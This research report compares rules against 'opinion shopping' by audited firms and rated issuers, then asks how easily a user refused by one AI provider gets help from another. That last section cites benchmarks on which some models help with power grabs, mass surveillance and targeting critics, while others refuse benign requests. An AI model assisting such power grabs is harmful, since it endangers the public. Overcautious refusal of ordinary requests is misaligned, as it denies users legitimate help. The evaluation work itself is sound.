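The United States has only the mildest of these. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work must leave a public company's audit after five years. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms as well, but Congress left that out of the law. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid the board from requiring it. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB dropped the idea anyway.

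The European Union did adopt firm rotation. Regulation 537/2014 limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, bank or insurer. Member states can allow ten more years if the company puts the work out to tender, or fourteen more if two firms share the audit. From 2020, companies had to end their longest-standing audit relationships.

The EU also applied rotation to a small part of the ratings market. Since 2013, it has limited an agency paid by the issuer to four years of rating new re-securitisations from the same originator. Re-securitisations are securities backed by other securitised debt, as many CDOs were. Banks have sold few of them since the financial crisis, so the rule has rarely applied.

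### Firm rotation in Italy, Spain and elsewhere

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975. A company hires an auditor for three years and can renew twice, so it must change after nine. Lee and co-authors (2024) summarise the Italian research in *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping*, and the findings are mixed. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that incoming auditors worked longer hours for lower fees and allowed more discretionary accruals, a sign of less reliable accounts. Corbella and colleagues (2015), with a larger sample, found that rotation was associated with lower accruals after controlling for fees. Horton and colleagues (2020) found that changing the firm had no effect beyond that of changing the partner. Lee and co-authors also cite Kwon and colleagues (2014), who found that firm rotation in South Korea raised audit fees and hours but did not improve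 audit quality.

The mixed results may partly reflect timing. An outgoing auditor knows that a successor will soon review its work, and it has no future fees from the client to protect. A new auditor does have future fees to protect, doesn't expect a successor's review soon, and knows little about the client. Another Italian study by Cameran and colleagues, from 2016, found that auditors were more cautious in their last years with a client than in their first. In Belgium, where auditors serve fixed three-year terms, Vanstraelen (2000) found that they were more likely to give an unfavourable opinion in the final year. Whether rotation appears to help can therefore depend on which years a researcher compares.

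Spain adopted both rotation and retention in 1988 but withdrew them in 1995, before they took effect. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found that auditors were about as likely to issue going-concern opinions before the withdrawal as after it. This shows at most that the prospect of rotation did not change auditors' behaviour.

In China, by contrast, accounts improved after 2004 at companies owned by the central government. Discretionary accruals fell and auditors gave more unfavourable opinions. But the government had introduced rotation, retention and control over appointments at once, so nobody can say which of them helped.

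### Did Korea's rules reduce shopping or disguise it?

Most of this research measures the quality of accounts, which can change for reasons unrelated to shopping. Lee and co-authors tested shopping itself in South Korea, which introduced mandatory retention and rotation at different times. Starting in 1997, companies on the main stock exchange had to keep an auditor for three years. The exchange for smaller, growing companies followed in 2002. In 2006 the government also required companies to change audit firms after six years, and those already past the limit had to change immediately. The financial regulator soon complained that rotation cost too much for what it achieved, and in 2009 parliament voted to end it from 2011.

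Korean auditors rarely qualify an opinion and instead put their doubts into explanatory paragraphs. The researchers therefore classified the wording of the audit reports, and counted an opinion as unfavourable if it contained harmful language, for example about financial distress or dealings with related companies. About 55% of the reports met this definition.

They then applied Lennox's method to 12,867 company-years from 2000 to 2009. This method also counts companies that stay with a lenient auditor as shoppers. Retention lowered the chance that a company counted as a shopper by about 14 percentage points, and rotation then raised it back by about the same amount.

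The rotation result is weaker than the retention result. Rotation began for all listed companies in the same year, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that changed after 2006 could have caused the increase. Once Lee and co-authors allowed for differences between years, the effect was only marginally significant. The retention result depends on a comparison with just two years, 2000 and 2001, when companies on the smaller exchange could still change auditors freely. When the researchers repeated the test on the 4,341 company-years in which companies had a real choice, and allowed for differences between years, neither rule had a significant effect.

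*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (Lee, 2025) looks for "disguised opinion shopping" in the same period, in which a company gets the auditor it wants because the law happens to require that choice. For example, a company with a lenient auditor may welcome a rule that forbids it to leave.

The study first used companies that were free to choose to estimate how old and new auditors would treat a given client. It then applied those estimates to 7,456 company-years in which a rule had dictated the choice, and inferred which auditor each company would have preferred. If the rule gave the company that auditor, it counted as a disguised shopper:

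| Rule | Company-years | Rule matched the inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep the auditor | 6,962 | 57.9% |
| Had to change the auditor | 494 | 36.4% |

Under retention, the disguised shoppers received fewer unfavourable opinions than the other companies. They also had higher discretionary accruals and more irregular patterns in their published figures, and were more likely to keep the same auditor once they could choose again. Under rotation, the disguised shoppers did not differ from the others on any of these measures.

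The difference in opinions partly results from the method, because the study defines the preferred auditor as the one less likely to give an unfavourable opinion. The accruals and irregular figures are better evidence, since the model did not use them to sort the companies. But they do not show motive, because a rule may match a company's preference by accident, as *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* acknowledges.

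The first study finds that retention reduced shopping and the second finds shopping under retention. Both can be true, because the studies measure different things. Suppose that ten companies have strict auditors and want to leave, while ten others have lenient auditors and want to stay. If they are free to choose, all twenty get what they want. A retention rule keeps the first ten with their strict auditors, so the number of successful shoppers falls by half. The other ten keep their lenient auditors, and their accounts are no better than before. The first study would find the drop from twenty to ten, and the second would find the ten that remain.

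The results for rotation are harder to reconcile. By the second study's estimates, rotation separated 314 of the 494 companies from the auditor they would have preferred to keep, which should have made shopping rarer. One explanation is that rotation made audit firms compete harder, which benefited companies that had not yet reached the six-year limit. Samjung-KPMG built a showroom to demonstrate its audits, and Anjin-Deloitte said it had sent proposals to every company that had to change. Firms competing this hard may have gone easier on clients in general. But the increase in the first study may also be a coincidence, and the second study had so few forced changes that it could have missed a real effect. New auditors may also, according to that study, know too little about any client for differences between clients to show.

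A retention rule probably protects strict auditors from dismissal, but it protects lenient ones too. It also makes the first choice matter more, because a company that picks a lenient auditor can count on keeping it.

### When the regulator chooses the auditor

Under an assignment rule, the client doesn't choose even its first auditor. The rule works only if the client must have an auditor. The law requires listed companies to have one, but nobody has to ask an AI model for help.

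South Korea has more experience than most countries with assigning auditors to companies. Until 1984 its institute of accountants assigned every company's auditor. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) reports that people thought this led to poor audits because it gave auditors no reason to improve. The government then let companies choose, and people blamed the poor audits on competition instead. From 1991 the regulator assigned auditors to selected companies, such as those with heavy debts or errors in their accounts. It ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then matched the two lists, so a company could hardly predict which firm it would get.

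The researchers used data from 1993 to 2008 to compare years when these companies had an assigned auditor with years when they chose their own, and with companies that always chose their own. Assigned auditors spent fewer hours, and their clients had larger discretionary accruals. Other measures showed no consistent difference. A later version by Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) also found no improvement.

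Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found lower discretionary accruals at companies with assigned auditors. Bae, Kallapur and Rho reproduced this result only when they compared these companies with companies that had never had an assigned auditor. The result changed when they included the years in which the companies with assigned auditors had chosen their own, which suggests that the two groups differed for reasons other than the assignment.

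Their comparison also has a weakness, because the regulator often stepped in when a company was in trouble. The assigned years may therefore have been the company's worst, which could hide an improvement. The researchers argue that troubled companies put the most pressure on auditors and so should have gained the most from assignment. Both arguments are reasonable, and the data do not show which effect was larger.

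Assignments usually lasted a year or two, so an assigned auditor could still hope the client would keep it afterwards. That hope was fairly weak, since companies replaced the auditor after 47% of assignments, compared with about 15% of the time when they had chosen the auditor themselves. The results were similar for assignments of more than three years, when the auditor knew it would have to leave.

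In an experiment with a hypothetical loss, Korean auditors seemed less willing to accept aggressive accounting if the regulator had assigned them, according to *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020). However, they had no fees at stake in the experiment. Investors also seemed to trust assigned auditors more, though they may have been mistaken. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* found that from 1994 to 2002 share prices responded more favourably to profits that an assigned auditor had checked.

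After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, South Korea made it routine for the regulator to assign auditors. Under a law that took effect in November 2018, a listed company that has chosen its auditors for six years must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. Researchers disagree about the results. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that assignment was associated with better reporting, measured mainly by whether companies artificially evened out their profits from year to year. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) used data for 2017 to 2022 and found that audit quality fell on average after assignment. It improved only where the previous auditor had served for six years or more.

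The second study may explain part of the disagreement. The rule applies to any company that has chosen its own auditor for six years, even if it has used several. If assignment helps mainly by ending long relationships, many companies have had to change auditors unnecessarily. The study recommends limiting assignment to companies that have kept the same auditor for all six years.

The Korean Accounting Association evaluated the reforms for the government and found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to Asia Economy's *Korean Accounting Association Announces Research Results on Three Major Accounting Reform Systems*. Discretionary accruals did fall in the year before assignment. Companies argued that the prospect of a new auditor would have had this effect no matter who chose the auditor. That fits the evidence from Italy and Belgium that auditors become stricter shortly before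 they leave.

The costs are clearer. From 2017 to 2021 average audit fees rose by 84.1%, while the hours auditors worked rose by only 38.4%. Some of the increase in fees came from other reforms, including minimum audit hours and stricter checks on internal controls. But fees under the new assignments rose by 44.85% in 2020 alone. Companies in South Korea still pay the auditor they are assigned, and because they cannot refuse it, they have little power to bargain over the price.

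The regulator surveyed 156 companies that had newly been assigned auditors, and those that replied complained about high fees and saw little improvement in quality, according to Asia Economy's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies*. Foreign investment banks, domestic pension funds and rating agencies took a more favourable view. This is roughly what one would expect, because companies pay for a strict audit and investors get most of the benefit.

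The government has since loosened the rule for some companies and planned tighter supervision of auditors. From May 2025 the regulator could postpone assignment for three years if a company oversaw its audits well. Competition for clients was still a concern. Asia Economy's *Companies with Shorter Audit Input Hours to Be Prioritized for Inspection* reports that average audit hours at listed companies fell from 2,458 in 2022 to 2,348 in 2025. In February 2026 the regulator announced it would inspect firms with unusually low hours first.

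### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence for assigning auditors to clients comes from a randomised experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could stay with a factory for more than three years in a row.

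These rules had not produced honest reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all.

The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
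- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system. There, auditors had reported 29% of all pollution readings as within the legal limit when the colleges found that they were above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The readings for airborne particles show this most clearly:

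| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The remaining gap for particles suggests that some auditors still misreported their figures. Duflo and colleagues also found a large drop in false reports when they compared reports by the same audit firm under both systems, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

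The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, cleaned up. A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1%. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Water pollution clearly fell, but the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

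### Which part of the package mattered?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. But reports had already become more honest in the first year, before the bonuses for accuracy, so the other changes must have had some effect. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but not under the old one. This suggests that the bonuses helped too, although the researchers had not randomised their timing.

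The re-checks themselves probably also made reporting more accurate. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, where the client still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues, who call this evidence tentative, suggest that these firms had realised they could be caught there too.

There is no separate evidence on random assignment or central payment, only an argument that the parts of the scheme needed each other. If factories could still choose, auditors known for leniency would still attract business, even with occasional re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, an assigned auditor could take a bribe or skip the work. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, honest auditors would lose money.

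South Korea's experience supports this argument. Its regulator chose the auditor, but the company still paid, and no second team repeated the audit within weeks. Assigning auditors with few other changes has shown no clear benefit there, while the full set of changes worked in Gujarat. The comparison with Gujarat is loose because pollution is much easier to re-check than accounts. A college can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a second auditor cannot quickly find out whether a company will survive the year.

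Gujarat later adopted most of the package. In 2012 its regulator approved random assignment, a preset fee and re-checks by academic experts, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which credit rating agency gave a new structured security its first rating. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, instead told the SEC to study the idea and then introduce such a system unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but it never introduced the system, and issuers still choose their agencies. Assigning agencies would have stopped issuers from picking the most lenient one, but it would not have shown whether the assigned agency's ratings were accurate, which can take years to find out.

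## Did disclosure rules and liability stop the shopping?

Rotation and assignment rules limit which professional a client can use. Other rules leave that choice open but expose the client's search, punish the adviser who gives a bad opinion, or remove the benefit the client hoped to gain from shopping. Companies kept shopping under the disclosure rules. Liability made rating agencies more cautious, perhaps too cautious. Rules that reduce the benefit of a shopped opinion look the most promising, but there is little evidence on how well they work.

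### Reporting a change of auditor

A US public company that changes its auditor must file a notice called Form 8-K within four business days. According to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, the company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned, whether the auditor's report included a going-concern warning, and whether the two had disagreed. A disagreement is any unresolved difference over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report. The company must also ask the departing auditor for a letter confirming or disputing the company's account, and file it.

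The rules also cover part of the search, since a company must disclose whether it consulted the new auditor about an accounting question or a likely audit opinion before hiring it. PLI, which trains lawyers, reproduces a 2008 filing in which a company said it had not consulted PricewaterhouseCoopers on any such matter in the previous two financial years.

Lennox thought these rules might make shopping rarer in the United States than in the UK, where companies did not have to notify the stock exchange of a new auditor. US auditors also had to tell the SEC themselves when they lost a client, so a company could not easily hide the change. A 1982 study by Smith and Nichols found that share prices fell when a company reported a disagreement. Yet Lennox attributed 17% of US auditor dismissals in the late 1990s to shopping. Shopping may have been more common without the rules, but there was no comparable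 group of US companies exempt from them to check this against.

The disclosure rules also leave a lot out. Companies do not have to explain why they dismissed an auditor, and most of those in Lennox's data did not. A company that asks three firms for their views and then keeps its current, lenient auditor has no change of auditor to report.

### Making the second adviser call the first

A separate rule applies to the firm that a shopper approaches. Under the PCAOB's *AS 6105*, if a company asks another accountant for a view on a specific transaction, or on the opinion its accounts might receive, that accountant should consult the company's current auditor. The accountant has to ask management's permission first. The current auditor can then reveal that it has already reached a different conclusion, or that management disputes its advice.

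The standard also bars accountants from writing reports on hypothetical transactions. Otherwise a company could describe its own deal without naming itself, and the accountant could not know that another firm had already said no. But the standard covers oral advice only if the accountant concludes that the client will treat it as an important factor in its decision. It also exempts newsletters, articles and speeches, from which a company can often work out a firm's position.

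The second firm has to ask about the first auditor's view but can still disagree with it. The partners who took over the North Carolina associations knew that two firms had lost the work for refusing, and they approved the accounts anyway. Consultation is more useful when the second firm would be lenient only because it lacks the facts. Nobody knows how often a phone call between the two accountants ends a search in such cases, because those calls leave no public record.

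### Why shopping survived Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act put independent audit committees in charge of hiring the auditor, and Desai and colleagues explain why this should reduce shopping. A manager may take a going-concern opinion as personal criticism and want to punish the auditor, but committee members do not run the company, so they have less reason to feel insulted. Even before the Act, Lennox had found signs that committees objected to shopping, though independent members tended to leave afterwards.

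Opinion shopping among distressed companies fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, according to the American Accounting Association, but then returned to its level before the PCAOB's creation in 2003. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have frightened companies and auditors for a few years. The fall could have had another cause, which is hard to rule out because every US public company came under the Act at about the same time.

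One reason for the recovery may be that independent committees do not always want a strict auditor. A going-concern opinion can lower the share price, trigger a credit downgrade and make it harder to borrow. The committee of a struggling company may believe that shareholders are better off with a more optimistic auditor. Committees also have little reason to question reappointing an auditor who has raised no problems, and researchers count some of those reappointments as shopping.

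Companies could also still find willing auditors. The American Accounting Association reports that the audit firms with the most clients who had switched to shop for an opinion tended to be outside the Big 4, with weaker reputations and less money to lose in a lawsuit. Their audits of other clients were worse too, so a firm's leniency can also hurt investors in companies that didn't shop.

### Showing the data to rival rating agencies

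An outside rating agency can't easily challenge a generous rating of a mortgage security if only the agencies that the issuer hired have seen the loan data. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, which took effect in June 2010, the issuer must post on a password-protected website whatever it gives the hired agencies, so that other agencies can use it to produce unsolicited ratings. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, this should make it harder for issuers to press for an inflated rating, because a rival's lower rating could expose it.

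In practice, rivals rarely spoke up. About two years after the rule began, Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict* counted four public disagreements by Fitch and one each by S&P and Moody's. It gives several reasons:

- Rating a complex deal takes a lot of work, and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating.
- Agencies feared that issuers would sue them for revealing confidential information, although a lawyer who worked on such deals thought this risk was small.
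- An agency had to rate at least one in ten of the deals it examined, so many preferred not to look.
- An agency that criticises an issuer's deal may lose the issuer's next one.

The last reason is the conflict of interest that the rule was supposed to weaken. The rule also had the side effect of making lenders reluctant to talk to any of the agencies, since all of them had to receive the same information at the same time. An executive at Redwood Trust, a company that sold mortgage securities, said the rule had nearly ended such conversations.

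Disclosure improved somewhat. Redwood voluntarily told investors that it had consulted Moody's on a 2011 deal and dropped the agency after they disagreed about earthquake risk. The offering document for a 2012 Credit Suisse deal disclosed that Fitch had wanted more protection against losses before it would give an AAA. Disclosures like these help investors correct for shopping because they reveal a rating that the issuer turned down.

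The industry's views were mixed. A Fitch executive said in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* that all the agencies now knew they were getting the same information. But Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* (2014) reports that another agency, Morningstar, said in November that issuers still tightly controlled the choice of agency and that shopping continued. Morningstar also said that agencies had not lowered their standards so far. It was competing for the same work, so it had an interest in complaining about shopping.

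Owlett's (2016) undergraduate thesis, *A Re-Examination of Rating Shopping and Catering using Post-Crisis Data on CDOs*, fits that description. In its small sample of 458 deals from 2009 to 2013, those rated AAA by both S&P and Moody's had fewer downgrades than those with one rating, the reverse of what Griffin and colleagues found for pre-crisis deals. Owlett concluded that catering had faded but that issuers still shopped through informal talks before hiring an agency. CDO ratings faced little stress in the years after the crisis, so this evidence is only suggestive.

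Another SEC rule, 17g-7, requires agencies to publish their rating histories. Investors can use these histories to see which agencies have been too generous, but not which ratings an issuer heard about and rejected.

### The agencies refuse to be liable

A company that sells securities to the US public must first file a registration statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contains a serious error. Auditors and other experts who let the company quote them share this liability for their own part, unless they can prove they investigated properly. An SEC rule exempted rating agencies from this liability until Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act cancelled the exemption on July 22, 2010. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013), a company then needed an agency's consent to include its rating, and an agency that consented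 became liable as an expert.

The agencies refused to consent to the use of their ratings in offering documents. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out, but the SEC required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose the rating if the sale depended on getting one, as it usually did. Without the agencies' consent, those issuers could neither include the ratings nor legally omit them. Ford's finance company had to pull a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

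The SEC's staff relented the same week. On July 22, Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that issuers could leave out the ratings for six months. Ford went ahead with its sale. The agencies had not changed their minds by November, so the staff extended the relief "pending further notice" in the letter *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (SEC, 2010). The staff argued that public sales of these securities would otherwise stop and investors would lose the protections of registration.

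According to a summary by Hamilton (2011), the attorney general of Massachusetts objected that the SEC could instead have recognised new agencies willing to accept liability. That would have taken time, and investors might not have trusted unfamiliar agencies. Still, the SEC's indefinite relief removed any pressure to test whether they would. The relief was still in force in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022) argued that it defeated the clear intent of Congress.

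The agencies succeeded because they all refused. If one of the large agencies had accepted liability, issuers could have hired it, and the others would have had to choose between risking lawsuits and losing business.

### Did the remaining liability improve ratings?

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did take effect. Investors suing a rating agency for fraud no longer had to show that it knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth, only that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies.

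Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate by comparing ratings from 2006 to July 2010 with those from the following two years. After the Act, the odds that a bond had a speculative-grade rating (below BBB−, or "junk") were 1.19 times as high, holding other factors constant. The odds of a false warning, meaning a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, with share prices falling by 1.2% on average, compared with 2.5% before the Act.

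Dimitrov and colleagues think this happened because the penalties work in only one direction. Investors may sue an agency if a company it rated highly defaults, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating on a company that survives. The agencies therefore lowered ratings to protect themselves, even when their analysis did not justify it, and investors learned to discount the downgrades. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which is where Moody's and S&P had the most future business to protect.

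Their measure of false warnings is crude. If 4% of the bonds with a particular speculative-grade rating normally default within a year, the other 96% count as false warnings even though the rating is accurate. A wave of justified downgrades would also produce more false warnings.

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, used a wider set of tests. These covered how well ratings ranked companies by risk, how stable they were and how early they warned of defaults. deHaan found almost no sign that corporate ratings had got worse after the crisis, and most tests suggested that they had improved. Lenders did rely on them less, but deHaan attributes this to the reputation the agencies had lost over mortgage securities. Reliance on Fitch, which had played a smaller part in that failure, fell by less. Lenders also began to use ratings more again later in the period,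 while Dodd-Frank was still in force, which is hard to explain if the Act had made ratings less informative.

Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, followed bond prices until 2014 and separated financial companies, whose risks are harder to assess, from others. Their results for non-financial companies contradict those of Dimitrov and colleagues:

| Study | Bonds | Average price fall around a downgrade, earlier period | After Dodd-Frank |
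|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov and colleagues | Non-financial | 1.02% (2006 to July 2010) | 0.65% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues | Non-financial | 0.70% (before the crisis) | 1.10% |
| Jankowitsch and colleagues | Financial | 0.45% (before the crisis) | 0.24% |

The results may differ partly because of the earlier period chosen for comparison. Dimitrov and colleagues included the crisis years, when prices reacted most strongly according to Jankowitsch and colleagues, so the later reactions may look weak by comparison. Dimitrov and colleagues got similar results after controlling for economic conditions. But they had less than two years of data after the Act, so the longer study is better evidence of the Act's lasting effects.

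The evidence from Europe is closer to Dimitrov and colleagues' account. The EU began regulating rating agencies in 2009, put them under a new authority's supervision in 2011, and made them liable to investors in 2013. In *Regulating rating agencies*, Jones, Alsakka and colleagues (2022) studied ratings of 758 banks and other financial institutions from 2006 to 2016. Inflated ratings became less common, but unjustified downgrades and false warnings increased. Investors reacted less to downgrades and, for some agencies, more to upgrades, presumably because a cautious agency upgrades only when it is sure. Jones and colleagues partly credit the European authority's readiness to impose fines. However, only one of the five fines they list, for €30,000, came before their data ended, so the agencies must have been responding mainly to supervision and the threat of penalties.

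Excessive caution also harms borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that US companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. They suggest the rated companies were trying to avoid a further downgrade.

None of this shows that issuers stopped shopping. Caution lowers every agency's ratings, but issuers can still take advantage of the differences between agencies. If agencies typically err by one notch, the best of three independent ratings is on average 0.85 notches too high. If fear of lawsuits then leads every agency to subtract a notch, the best of three is on average only 0.15 notches too low, but a single agency's rating is a full notch too low. Even an honest issuer may therefore have to shop to get an accurate rating.

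### Lawsuits and penalties against auditors and tax advisers

Auditors already had the expert liability that rating agencies refused. An auditor may lose a client by giving an unnecessary going-concern warning, but may be sued for giving no warning before a bankruptcy. Desai and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Geiger and others, which found that the share of bankrupt companies that had received a warning rose from 40% before Enron's collapse to 70% afterwards.

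Fear of lawsuits probably contributed to this increase, but Enron's collapse also destroyed its auditor and led to a new law and a new regulator. The figures also leave out healthy companies, so we can't tell from them whether auditors became better at predicting bankruptcies or caught more of them by giving more warnings to everyone.

Liability deters an audit firm only if the firm has something to lose, and deters it more the more it has to lose. Desai and colleagues cite Dye's (1991) argument that auditors with more wealth at risk have more reason to report accurately. This fits their own finding that companies shopping to avoid a going-concern opinion succeeded more often by moving to smaller audit firms. Stricter liability may therefore push risky clients towards the auditors least able to compensate investors.

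The penalties on tax shelter firms were far heavier. KPMG paid $456 million, almost four times what it had earned from the shelters that the Senate examined. A firm that considered only these two sums would still sell the shelters if it thought the chance of paying the penalty was below 27%. The real deterrent is stronger because a firm also risks going out of business, as Jenkens & Gilchrist did, and a conviction can cause that.

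In 2004 Congress raised the penalty for promoters who make false statements about a shelter's tax benefits to 50% of their income from it. A promoter who paid this penalty every time would still keep half the income, so the penalty works only alongside others, such as prosecution.

### Taking away what the opinion was worth

A client has less reason to shop for a favourable opinion if it brings no reward. In the US, the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 reduced that reward by restricting the use of an adviser's opinion as proof of good faith for certain tax-avoidance transactions that taxpayers must report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An opinion no longer counts if the adviser helped to organise or sell the transaction and had a stake in it, if a promoter arranged to pay the adviser, if the fee depended on the tax saved, or if the opinion rests on unreasonable assumptions.

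Letters like the ones Brown & Wood wrote while working with KPMG would probably fail this test, but a taxpayer could still look for an independent lawyer with a generous view of the law.

The Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act of 2010 closed that route for transactions without economic substance. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. If it fails either test, the taxpayer owes the 20% penalty even if lawyers approved the transaction, and the penalty rises to 40% if the transaction was not adequately disclosed.

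This reduces the demand for flattering opinions but not for accurate ones. A taxpayer still wants to know whether a transaction will survive a challenge, and now has more reason to find a lawyer who will point out its weaknesses. The lower penalty for disclosed transactions also encourages taxpayers to disclose doubtful ones to the IRS.

But the rule treats honest mistakes and deliberate abuse alike. The test is vague enough that competent lawyers can disagree about it, and a taxpayer who took careful, independent advice has no defence if a court sides with the IRS. Some taxpayers will give up legitimate transactions to be safe. Partly for this reason, until 2022 the IRS required its examiners to get a senior official's approval before applying the penalty. The effect of the two laws is also hard to measure, because prosecutions and lawsuits were already bringing down the tax shelter boom.

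The evidence from credit ratings is better. Dodd-Frank told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, many of which had favoured investment-grade bonds, those rated BBB− or higher. Under those rules, a company rated investment grade by only one of S&P and Moody's had good reason to seek a third rating. *The Game Changer* reports that after the Act, companies near this boundary were less likely to get a third rating for new bonds, and the third rating had much less effect on the interest they paid when S&P and Moody's disagreed. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that the extra fall in price when a bond dropped below the boundary almost disappeared after the Act.

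State insurance regulators did the opposite in their 2021 reform, which made a slightly better rating more valuable, and insurers turned to private ratings.

A regulator that stops relying on ratings needs another way to judge risk, which may be expensive and will have errors of its own.

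## How easily can a user refused by one AI provider get help from another?

Unlike a company that changes auditors, a user refused by one AI provider can try another within seconds and leave no public trace. Nobody has to report the refusal, and the second provider normally doesn't know about it.

In published tests, at least one model would have helped with most of the requests that others refused. There is much less evidence on how many users try another provider after being refused.

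### How far refusals differ

The widest comparison is PowerBench, a test of 24 models that Martorell and colleagues published in October 2026. The gap in refusal rates between the strictest and most lenient models is large across all requests about power, and larger for requests to take power from somebody else (power grabs). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 2.6% of power-grab requests, and xAI's Grok 4.3 refused 53.1%.

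Models refused more often when more people stood to lose. On average, they refused to help with 13.8% of power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society. In one of the society-wide cases, the chair of a national records commission asks how best to gain personal authority to settle contested public facts, a power currently held by a citizens' assembly. Eighteen of the 24 models refused, and the other six helped at least in part. A user who was refused by one model and then tried the others in random order would have had a 26% chance of getting help from the next one and a 62% chance within three more tries.

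Models that refused more of one kind of request tended to refuse more of every kind, including requests that shifted no power, such as how to raise one's own dose of a prescribed drug. So someone who has used several assistants for ordinary work may already know which is most likely to help. The pattern also suggests that the differences between models come more from general caution than from what each developer thinks about power grabs.

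The researchers found no clear difference between US and Chinese developers. The Chinese models refused 17.7% to 34.9% of power grabs, and the three most lenient models were all American. Of the 24 models, the lenient Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the second-largest share of requests on OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to reach many companies' models.

The requests behind these figures were fairly mild. None asked for illegal or harmful means, and helping with some of them was reasonable. For example, only one model refused to help a senior architect argue for replacing the firm's managing partner. The figures also cover only the first reply to each request, so they don't show what a persistent user could get from the same model.

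They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, although many models reason by default. When they turned it on for eight of the models, the odds of refusal fell by about four-fifths at the higher of two settings. Grok 4.3's refusal rate for power grabs dropped by 41 percentage points, to about 12%, while three other models hardly changed. Reasoning probably narrows the gap between strict and lenient models, but only by making some strict models more lenient, which makes help easier to find.

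Finally, an automated judge decided whether each reply gave significant help. It agreed with most human graders on 88% of a sample of 60 replies, but it did not assess how good the help was. A lenient model may do worse work, so a user who needs a complicated program may gain little from its help.

### Openly authoritarian requests

Two other tests used requests that are harder to defend. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five models in March 2026 with requests that drew on the methods of past authoritarian governments. They included building a mass surveillance system and using customer data to find and target a company's critics. When Hall asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 helped with half of the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

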